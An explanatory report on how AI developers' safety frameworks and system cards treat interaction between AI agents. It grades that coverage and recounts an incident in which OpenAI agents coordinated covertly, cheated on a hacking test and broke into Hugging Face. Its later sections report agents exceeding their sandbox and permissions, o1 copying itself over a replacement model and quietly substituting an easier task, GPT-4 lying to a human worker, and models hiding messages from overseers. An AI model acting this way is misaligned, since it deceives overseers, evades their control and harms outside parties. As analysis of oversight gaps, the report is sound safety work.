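# How frontier AI developers' safety frameworks and system cards treat interaction between AI agents

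## Safety frameworks, system cards and what counts as covering multi-agent settings

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Since 2023, many of them have published two kinds of safety document. A safety framework is a standing policy on which severe risks the company assesses and what it does when they appear. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is released with a model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Most of this safety work examines one model at a time, but developers increasingly sell their models as agents, which pursue tasks over many steps, using tools and acting on their surroundings. Agents encounter other agents, and any situation in which one agent's behaviour affects another's is a multi-agent setting. Such settings can produce harms that no test of a single model would show, so it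 matters whether the frameworks and cards address them, and how seriously.

### The documents and who writes them

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write their own, and four more joined later. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Their policies most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Some also cover manipulation, or a model that escapes human control. METR also tabulated the threats that each policy covers, and interaction between AI agents is not listed for any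 of the twelve. The table can miss a brief mention within a policy, but it does show which threats the policies emphasise.

Most such measures remain voluntary, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report*, though a few governments have begun to turn them into law. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, cites laws in California, New York and the European Union that build on the companies' frameworks. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the law known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and release a transparency report with every new frontier model. A system card can serve as that report.

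The system card developed from the model card, a short document, first proposed in 2018, on what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) traces the move from models to whole systems to Meta, which argued that risk arises in the whole product, including the data and software around the model. Today's system cards are far longer than the original model cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers forbidden content, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), factual errors, misaligned behaviour and bias, then checks the models against the company's framework. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 presents the tests done under the company's framework first.

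*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared recent documentation from Google, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and found large differences in scope and depth. Across 100 model cards, more than 90% included the technical categories, while the safety-critical ones often appeared in fewer than half. If a thin card omits multi-agent settings, the omission is therefore weak evidence, but it is stronger evidence in a long card with whole chapters on agents.

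Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues how large the overall risk from its models is. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Each report covers all the models the company has released and some that it uses only internally. The company has to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

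The developers' own staff write these documents. Outside evaluators supply some of the tests, and Anthropic is working towards public reviews of its risk reports by independent experts, but the developer still decides most of what the public sees. California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but allows redactions to protect trade secrets and security. So a company may have considered a topic internally even if its public documents don't mention it.

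### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve policies that METR examined include such thresholds. To set one, the developer starts from a threat model, a plausible path from an AI model to severe harm, and works out what the model would have to be able to do for harm to occur that way. The developer then tests its models for signs of that ability.

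OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of model capability, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model opens a new kind of route to such harm and needs safeguards while it is still being developed. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention.

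This happened in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its uses as an agent for risky actions. Four weeks later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level and described the protections that came with it. Crossing a threshold therefore need not stop a release, but it changes what the company has to do first.

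OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do. Such thresholds don't naturally cover a danger that arises only when models interact, unless the developer writes one for a group of models.

### Four multi-agent settings

In the most familiar setting, an agent called an orchestrator splits up a task and hands the parts to other agents, called subagents. For example, an assistant asked to plan a week in Lisbon might send one subagent to look for flights and another to compare hotels, then combine their findings into a plan. A simpler form of delegation has already reached ordinary users in GPT-Live-1, a voice model that OpenAI built to pass more complex work to the company's other models.

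Many copies of one model can also work side by side without an orchestrator. An online shop might run two hundred copies to answer customers' emails. If the model misreads the refund rules, every copy gives customers the same wrong answer, and a copy asked to check another's answer may well agree with it. Copying software costs little, so developers have good reason to run a model in very large numbers.

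Other agents serve different people with different aims. For example, when a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiate over a used bicycle, each does its job properly by pushing the price in its own client's favor, even though both may run on the same model.

Agents from different developers also interact outside any one company's product. For example, a traveller's assistant built on one company's model may write to an airline's refund agent built on another's. Quite possibly, nobody has tested the two together.

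These settings overlap, since the bicycle agents could also come from different developers, but in practice they differ in who can study them. A developer can set up an orchestrator with subagents, or a thousand copies of an agent, in its own laboratory. It may have to coordinate with a competitor to learn how its agent behaves towards the competitor's, and commercial secrecy makes that harder.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

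*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes that last difficulty along with many others. It classifies what can go wrong by whether the agents have the same objective and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite a shared goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to make way for emergency vehicles by pulling to the right, as drivers do in the United States, and another to pull to the left, as drivers do in India. Although both copies had the same goal, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The experiment shows that two conventions can fail in combination even if each is safe among drivers who share it. It doesn't show how often agents miscoordinate in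 real use, because the researchers built in the conflict deliberately.

Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate and reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for another. For example, an assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later. If many assistants did this, nobody could get a table. The same problem arises with shared resources. In a 2024 simulation that Hammond and colleagues cite, language models had to share a fishing lake, a pasture and the burden of industrial pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time, though current models may do better.

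Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Margins then rose by 28% where two stations shared a market, which strongly suggests that the programs had learned to keep prices high. The evidence is indirect, and these programs were much simpler than today's agents. But the case illustrates why people worry about collusion. Software can arrive at it without instructions from anyone, because it is profitable.

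For AI developers, collusion that undermines oversight is the more pressing concern. Several safety methods rely on one model checking another, and they fail if the two collude. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the weaker GPT-3.5. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. But conflict and collusion may get worse as models become more capable, because in those cases the agents' objectives are at odds with what people want.

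The report also names seven risk factors behind these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that a group has and its members lack), and multi-agent security. Hammond and colleagues therefore criticise developers for building and testing their systems in isolation, since agents that are each safe can form an unsafe group. They also class the model card as a tool for documenting single systems.

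### Grading what a document covers

A developer can mention other agents in passing, run an experiment with them, or commit to acting on the result. This report uses four grades to distinguish these.

| Grade | What the document contains |
|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing about interaction between AI agents |
| Discussed | Interaction between AI systems as a possible source of harm, with no measurement |
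| Tested | An evaluation in which the model meets other AI agents, measuring either performance or harm |
| Tracked | A threshold or standing assessment for this risk in particular, with a stated consequence |

The split within "tested" matters because the two kinds of result measure different things. A customer can use a score for how much work a team of agents completes to judge whether the team is worth paying for, but the score doesn't show whether the agents covered for one another's mistakes.

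Here is a short system card, invented for illustration.

> *System card for "Heron 2" (invented)*
>
> *Teamwork.* An orchestrator with eight Heron 2 subagents finished 71% of our programming tasks, compared with 58% for a single agent.
>
> *Oversight.* We use one copy of Heron 2 to review code that another copy has written. The copies might collude, with the reviewer letting faults through on purpose. We plan to look into this.
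>
> *Cybersecurity.* Under our framework, a model that can break into a well-defended network without human help crosses the High threshold, and we hold it back until we have stronger safeguards. Heron 2 did not cross it.

The teamwork score counts as "tested", but only for performance, because agents worked with other agents and nobody checked for harm. The oversight passage counts as "discussed" because it mentions collusion but measures nothing. The cybersecurity passage counts as "absent" on interaction between agents because its threshold and consequence apply to hacking by one model, even though it looks the most rigorous. To reach "tracked", the imaginary company would have to commit to something like withdrawing Heron 2 as a reviewer if copies approve each other's planted faults above a set rate. One card can therefore receive several grades, and averaging them would hide the most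 useful information.

Developers use the word "tracked" in their own ways. OpenAI calls the dangers it measures most closely "Tracked Categories". Google DeepMind (2025) introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" in a post that it extended in April 2026. Neither label means that the company tracks interaction between agents.

Keyword counts are quick to produce but can mislead about whether a document covers interaction between AI agents. Anthropic's framework mentions "overall ecosystem risk" and the risks that "other AI systems" pose. Both phrases refer to rival developers and their models. Anthropic is comparing its share of the risk with theirs, and the models need not interact. "AI systems" in the plural is often just the general term for the technology. Even "agent" is unreliable, since in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons "agent design" means designing a chemical or biological agent.

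A search for "multi-agent" can also miss relevant passages. For example, OpenAI lists "colluding with oversight models" as one way a model might undermine its safeguards, which is a case of interaction between AI systems. It rates as "discussed" because it is one example within a broader category and has no threshold or assessment of its own. Each grade depends on whether the passage concerns one AI agent's effect on another, and on what the developer has measured or promised to do about it.

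## OpenAI from the GPT-4 system card to the 2025 Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* warned about interaction between AI systems in March 2023, six months before any company published a safety framework. OpenAI left the warning out of the first version of its Preparedness Framework later that year. The second version, from April 2025, restored one part of it, collusion between a model and the models that oversee it.

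### The GPT-4 system card

The GPT-4 system card lists twelve areas of risk that OpenAI explored, including "Interactions with other systems". Much of that section concerns tools. OpenAI had asked an outside expert to look for dangerous uses, and the expert connected GPT-4 to five tools, including a search engine for chemistry papers and a program that checks whether a supplier sells a given compound. Starting from a leukaemia drug, GPT-4 found similar chemicals that a customer could buy. The same method might find substitutes for a dangerous compound. This was not a multi-agent setting, however, because the tools only responded to GPT-4's requests and had no tasks of their own.

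OpenAI then argues more broadly that models work within complex systems of tools, people and organisations, so developers should test for harmful "system–system" feedback loops, in which AI systems react to one another. It gives algorithmic collusion as an example.

OpenAI also describes a risk it calls novel, which is that important decision-makers may independently take advice from models whose outputs "are correlated or interact in complex ways". For example, it warns that banks that all use GPT-4 to think about dangers in the economy could "create systemic risks that did not previously exist". If GPT-4 underestimated the danger of a fall in house prices, every bank that asked it would tend to make the same mistake at the same time.

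This passage rates as "discussed". The bank example is a borderline case of interaction between agents, since the copies of GPT-4 never exchange messages and people may still make the final decisions. Algorithmic collusion is clearly a multi-agent problem, but OpenAI didn't measure either collusion or the risk in the bank example.

The card also reports an experiment that did allow several copies of GPT-4 to work together. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside research group, early access to the model to test whether it could spread and gather resources on its own. ARC put GPT-4 in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make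 itself more robust.

ARC tested GPT-4 on parts of this problem, such as phishing a particular person, installing another language model on a new server, and hiding its traces. In one task, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

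In ARC's preliminary tests, GPT-4 was ineffective overall at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. ARC had only earlier versions of the model and could not fine-tune them for the task. OpenAI acknowledged that the released version had improved in ways relevant to the tests.

The experiment barely counts as "tested", and only for performance. ARC measured whether the program as a whole could do something dangerous. OpenAI does not report how often GPT-4 delegated to its copies or whether any copy misled or hindered another. Poor cooperation between the copies would have affected the result only by making the program more likely to fail.

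### The beta framework of December 2023

Nine months later, the company published its first framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It tracks four categories of risk:

- cybersecurity, meaning help with attacks on computer systems
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- persuasion, meaning the power to change what people believe or do
- model autonomy, which includes surviving without human help, copying itself and doing AI research

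Each category has four levels: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI committed to releasing only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and to continuing to develop only those that scored high or below.

None of the four risk categories includes the earlier concern about interacting systems. Every level describes what one model can do or help a person do. The framework's statement that risks "are likely to interact with each other" refers to the categories, as when a persuasive model is also good at hacking. The critical level for autonomy includes replication, which ARC had asked about, but the concern there is that people could not control a model that had escaped. It does not address how the model's copies would treat one another.

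OpenAI describes the categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Its own bank example would trip none of them, because a model could score low in all four and still give many banks the same bad advice. The example could be large enough to count, since the framework's definition of catastrophic risk includes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and a banking crisis can cost that much. OpenAI may have thought the scenario unlikely, or a matter for financial regulators, but it doesn't explain this in the framework.

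In the beta framework, OpenAI admits that its list of risk categories is almost certainly incomplete and asks its Preparedness team to look for "unknown unknowns" and argue for new categories where needed. This is sensible, but OpenAI already knew about interaction between AI systems, which it had described in March. The beta framework rates as "absent" on this topic.

### Tracked and research categories in version 2

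In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the beta version of its Preparedness Framework with one that divides risks into tracked categories and research categories. OpenAI measures the tracked categories at every major release and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. The research categories could also contribute to severe harm, but they don't meet the company's criteria for tracking, either because nobody can measure them rigorously yet or because they do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other dangers. For these categories, OpenAI promises to work on threat models and tests and to share summaries of its findings where feasible.

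| Category | Group | What the model might do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tracked | Help people create biological or chemical weapons |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Carry out or speed up cyberattacks |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Accelerate AI research, including research on itself |
| Long-range autonomy | Research | Carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction |
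| Sandbagging | Research | Perform differently in safety tests than in real use |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Research | Survive, copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown |
| Undermining safeguards | Research | Deceive its overseers or sabotage the measures that restrain it |
| Nuclear and radiological | Research | Help people create nuclear or radiological threats |

Version 2 gives replication lower priority than the beta did. Under the beta, a model that could survive and copy itself in the wild would have reached the critical level, and OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk before developing the model further. In version 2, OpenAI doesn't track replication because it considers the threat model too immature, though it may make replication a tracked category later.

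OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets out a possible response to models undermining safeguards, a category that includes collusion with oversight models. If a model is High or Critical in a tracked category and also proves able or inclined to undermine safeguards, the company would have to show that its safeguards still work. But this response depends on someone discovering the behaviour, and the framework names no test that would reveal collusion.

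In an appendix, OpenAI suggests that a monitoring model could supervise an agent, and that testers could train a deliberately hostile agent to see whether the monitor catches it. This test would bring two AI systems together and measure harm, but it assumes that the monitor doesn't collude with the agent it supervises. A colluding monitor could report every hostile agent used in the test and still fail to report the agent it colludes with. OpenAI also offers the test only as an example of what it might do, so the grade for collusion stays at "discussed".

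Version 2 could also cover a team of agents, because it applies to any "agentic system" that substantially extends what AI can do, including important ones that OpenAI uses only internally. An orchestrator with subagents might well qualify. Version 2 calls for tests with the best available software around the model, and OpenAI would then ask whether the team could, for example, break into a well-defended network. This would be a useful test of the team's combined capability, but it would not examine what the agents do to one another.

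### Would collusion meet the criteria for tracking?

A risk must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria to become a tracked category. The table applies them to two kinds of collusion. The verdicts are the author's, not OpenAI's, and are based on the evidence available when version 2 appeared.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Collusion against oversight | Price collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path to severe harm | Pass | Pass |
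| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Fail | Pass |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Pass, if the model has other dangerous abilities | Doubtful |
| Net new | An outcome beyond the reach of 2021 tools at the same scale or cost, or for the same attacker | Pass | Fail |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or have no feasible way to prevent afterwards | Pass | Fail |

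Collusion against oversight counts as plausible because each step in a path to harm is conceivable. A coding agent inside an AI company could plant a weakness in the software that confines it, and a second model that reviews its work could approve the change. The agent could later escape through that weakness and attack a power grid. Price collusion also has a clear path to harm, since agents that set prices for competing shops could learn to keep prices high.

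Severity depends on what else the model can do. A lenient reviewer doesn't make the agent any better at hacking, so the harm is severe only if the agent was already dangerous. Price collusion would have to spread through a large part of an economy to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the case of the German petrol stations fell far short of that.

Price collusion isn't net new, because pricing software was already raising margins years before 2021. By contrast, no AI model in 2021 could write and review code well enough for a company to rely on it without people. On a strict reading, collusion between AI models to sabotage code might not be net new either, since human employees could have conspired to sabotage their employer. But those employees would have had to recruit one another and risk exposure, whereas a company may itself assign one copy of a model to write code and another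 to review it.

People would feel the effects of an attack on a power grid immediately. Slower sabotage might be repairable if someone noticed it in time, but the reviewer was responsible for noticing it. High prices cause harm gradually, and a competition authority can fine the companies and make them change their software.

Researchers can measure price collusion by running pricing agents in a simulated market and comparing their prices with what competition would produce. Collusion against oversight is harder to measure. Researchers had already counted how often GPT-4 could slip hidden messages past an overseer, but collusion requires more than that ability. A reviewer that approves a planted fault may have missed it rather than colluded.

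In the system card for its reasoning model o1, OpenAI (2024) describes using GPT-4o to check o1's written reasoning for signs of deception. GPT-4o was 92% accurate on a small set of known cases, and it flagged 0.17% of about 100,000 responses. Ordinary accuracy tests like this provide some information about a monitor's honest mistakes, but they can't rule out that it is lenient toward one particular model when the stakes are high.

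Collusion against oversight fails one criterion, so OpenAI followed its own rules in placing it among the research categories. The rules themselves are open to question, because they deny a threshold to any danger that nobody has learned to measure, however severe. OpenAI could fairly reply that a threshold without a test would be an empty promise. Much then depends on whether the company builds the tests, and its system cards are the natural place to look for them.

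### The system cards of 2024 and 2025

Two tests in these cards do put one model against another, although OpenAI designed them to study the manipulation of people.

In MakeMePay, the model under test plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays the target, who has just received $100. The con artist tries to persuade the target to hand over money. In MakeMeSay, the model under test receives a secret codeword, such as "crate", and must get GPT-4o to say it in conversation. GPT-4o learns about the game only at the end, when it has to guess the codeword. The model under test wins if GPT-4o said the codeword first and then guesses wrong.

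Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* reported on MakeMePay in September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1. GPT-4o paid about 25% of the time before OpenAI added safeguards and about 11% afterwards. In December, OpenAI found that the full o1 got a payment in 27% of 1,000 conversations with safeguards, compared with 24% without them, though it took slightly less money in total with them. The full o1 also did about 20% better than GPT-4o at MakeMeSay.

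Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reported much higher rates. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations and won MakeMeSay 72% of the time. Asking for small amounts worked well, as when it pleaded that "even just $2 or $3" would help. Deep research, OpenAI's agent for writing long reports, got payments from GPT-4o less often but collected more money overall, 21% of what was available.

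These games count as "tested" for harm because one AI system gets another to act against its own interests. OpenAI used GPT-4o as a stand-in for a person, but the results are better evidence about models than about people, who may be more or less suspicious of a stranger asking for $3. The results are most relevant to a shopping agent that holds its user's money and meets a persuasive sales agent. Even there, they are only suggestive, because GPT-4o was playing a role in a chat and had no real user to protect.

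Persuasion was a tracked category under the beta framework, and the games were the only two persuasion tests in the system card's overview for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI rated medium. A model's results against GPT-4o could therefore affect whether OpenAI released the model. This arrangement didn't last, and in the GPT-4.5 card OpenAI said that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion, since real influence campaigns depend on things like repeated exposure and emotional reliance.

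Version 2 then dropped persuasion because it did not meet the criteria for severe harm. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI instead handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* assesses those models, the first released under version 2, against the three remaining tracked categories. Outside researchers still use MakeMeSay, and *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) uses a version with 50 codewords and 15 rounds of conversation.

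Other tests of o1 involved a second AI model but no interaction between agents. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, let o1 discover that its developers planned to replace it with a new model. In 2% of cases, o1 tried to copy itself over its successor. It did so only when Apollo had told it to pursue its goal strongly. This would have destroyed another AI system, but the successor was just a file in the scenario and could not respond. In its own replication tests, OpenAI asked o1 to install another language model on a server, much as ARC had asked GPT-4 to do. o1 could not complete the full tasks, and in several runs it quietly installed an easier model than the one requested. OpenAI doesn't mention any option for o1 to delegate to copies of itself.

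ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, could browse the web, run code and work with a user's files and other accounts. None of the tests in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) places it among other agents, although these abilities made the card the most likely of its period to include such a test. The *ChatGPT Agent* page of the AI Agent Index, an outside catalogue, lists hacking exercises, programming tasks and the replication of research papers, all of which the agent attempts alone.

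The tests of ChatGPT agent that come closest to covering interaction between AI agents are for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or other material the agent reads. ChatGPT agent ignored irrelevant or malicious instructions in 95% of cases when it used a visual browser. It resisted only 67% of attacks that told it to fetch private data, compared with 75% for an earlier OpenAI agent. Another AI agent could write such instructions and keep changing its approach until an attack worked. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on prepared sets of cases, so the results cannot show how well it would resist an attacker that adapts.

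The product's safeguards also depend on other AI models that monitor the agent. One model flags conversations about biology, and a second classifies whether the agent's answer is dangerous. On difficult examples, the second caught 84% of the dangerous material. FAR.AI, an outside testing group, warned that the heavy reliance on monitoring could become a single point of failure. OpenAI and its partners tested whether a human attacker could get past these defences, but the card reports no test of whether the agent itself could mislead the monitor or collude with it.

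This omission matters more because OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry. It did the same for GPT-5's reasoning model, according to the *GPT-5 System Card*. At that level, version 2 calls for safeguards that withstand any discovered tendency to undermine them. Because OpenAI reported no test for collusion, there was no discovered tendency to collude that the safeguards had to withstand. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the agent's system card, similarly complains that OpenAI said nothing there about misalignment and did not seem to measure autonomy, the ability that mattered most for it.

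OpenAI had some reason to put misuse first. Its threat model for biology involves a person who questions the agent for weeks or months, and in a simulated cyberattack the agent could not reach its goal until OpenAI gave it part of the solution. An agent that limited was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by colluding with its monitor. But the card does not make this argument or mention the possibility of collusion, so it rates as "absent" on interaction between agents.

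## OpenAI's 2026 documents and its agents' attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a year after the release of ChatGPT agent, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cheated together on a cybersecurity test that they were supposed to take separately. They found a way to exchange messages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since tested how its models respond to messages from other agents, and it has promised more tests and new training. It has not added interaction between agents to its Preparedness Framework.

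### The framework in force in 2026

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, still applied in the autumn of 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

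After the attack, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post from 18 August 2026, to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as after release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, but its link to the framework still led to the announcement of version 2. Web and news searches in early December found no later version.

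OpenAI therefore has the same three tracked categories, and none has a threshold for a group of agents. Collusion with oversight models remains one example within a research category, so the framework's grade stays at "discussed".

### The GPT-5.6 system card

OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models, of which Sol is the most capable, on 9 July 2026. The release included Ultra mode, which let ordinary users run a team of agents under an orchestrator. According to Cohen at Forkast News, Sol splits a request into smaller tasks in this mode and gives them to subagents that work in parallel and communicate with one another. The system card, however, has no chapter or section on how such agents affect one another.

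The card did introduce a test in which one AI system attacks another. OpenAI built an agent, GPT-Red, to find prompt injections and other instructions that would mislead its models. GPT-Red can generate new attacks, so the test goes beyond the prepared cases that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the success rate against prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Both cards therefore rate as "tested" for harm, but only for the case in which a hostile agent attacks another.

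The GPT-5.6 card also gives updates on two of OpenAI's research categories, undermining safeguards and sandbagging, and includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. So a risk in a research category can get regular attention even though it has no threshold.

OpenAI rated Sol's hacking ability as High but not Critical, because in its tests Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. It also found that Sol was more likely than the previous model to do things the user had not asked for, though it still did so rarely. On the day OpenAI published these findings, agents inside the company, some running on Sol, were already working together in a way the tests had not examined.

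### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each task has a hidden answer, called a flag, that an agent can reach by breaking into the program it has been given. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access and no permitted way to contact other agents.

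The agents got around this isolation by leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service that OpenAI had provided for a different purpose. This began during training in May, when an agent was missing a file it needed for its task and left a message asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board.

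OpenAI's staff saw parts of this early on. One team noticed messages between agents in late May. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August also describes an alert on 27 June, after which responders traced unusual activity to ExploitGym and the improvised board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and took it offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. The leaders of that response didn't know about the board or understand its importance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

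Three outside researchers then spent a total of six days at OpenAI to find out what the agents had done. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on the board. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary that about 1,200 agents were on the board and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Willison noted on his blog that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These figures cover only 7 to 13 July, because OpenAI limited the investigation to that week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own account is the only public one for May and June.

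The attack grew out of the agents' cheating on ExploitGym. Within four hours, they had found a way to get the flag on any task without solving it. Some had also read the test's public description and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, and some looked for genuine solutions on Hugging Face, guessing that it might store them. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's own scorer never made the check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

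Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its network. It connected the activity with Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

### How the agents influenced one another

OpenAI first described the message board publicly on 5 August, when its researchers Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton spoke at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reported from the talk that the agents had been working together for months before the attack. SC Media (2026) reported that a similar incident had occurred within OpenAI's own systems only days earlier.

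Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a slide that showed an agent's reasoning as it decided whether to continue the attack. One reason the agent gave was "peers doing it". In another case, an agent hesitated because Hugging Face had nothing to do with its assigned task. A second agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent took this as authorisation and continued, although no person had authorised anything.

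The agents also divided up the work. Some looked for weaknesses, some for passwords, and others handled communication. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected whatever might be useful to the group, which they called a "swarm". They did not always cooperate well, and one complained on the board that others were blocking its work and ignoring its requests to pause. So the incident was mainly collusion, with some miscoordination between the colluding agents.

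Several other agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would mean manipulating a real person. A few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. So copies of the same model could respond differently to the same board.

It is hard to tell how much the group changed its members' behaviour. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that joined may have needed little persuasion. Still, the agent that waited for a go-ahead had recognised the problem and stopped, and a message from another agent was enough to make it resume.

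The tests lacked most of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI left out the filters that block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure the most that its models could do. According to Anderson, the company also deliberately switched off monitoring and used models with "reduced cyber refusals", meaning that they were less likely to turn down hacking tasks. OpenAI describes the monitoring differently, saying that the AI systems that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour "did not run" on these tests because it had concentrated them on major training runs and on its employees' coding agents.

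OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate in hindsight, and an earlier warning would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Staff who received an alert in June had let the test continue.

### OpenAI's account of subagent training

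OpenAI believes its agents looked for collaborators partly because it had trained its models to work in teams. In some training tasks, a model can start a few subagents, hand them parts of the work and exchange information with them through a collaboration tool. Cooperation is useful in these tasks, and OpenAI thinks the models carried the habit over to tasks where they had no such tool and should have worked alone.

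After the attack, OpenAI searched the reasoning from millions of past runs and found rare cases of the same behaviour during training. Typically, an agent had left a note in a shared place as a reminder to itself or to test the system. Another agent found the note, inferred that other agents were present and began leaving messages there. Training then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

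This evidence fits OpenAI's explanation but does not prove it. The notes helped agents finish their tasks, and that alone could have taught a model to look for notes, even if it had never worked as a subagent. To separate the two causes, OpenAI could train a similar model without the collaboration tool and count how often it tried to contact other agents. OpenAI's post on the incident mentions no such comparison.

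The cause affects what a developer should do. If team training is the main cause, a company can change that training, for example by adding tasks in which models should ignore other agents. If the reward for finishing a task is enough to produce the behaviour, a company that trains no subagents could still have the problem.

### The new tests in the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight days after the technical report. The card includes a section on "unintended agent-to-agent communication", with two measurements that compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

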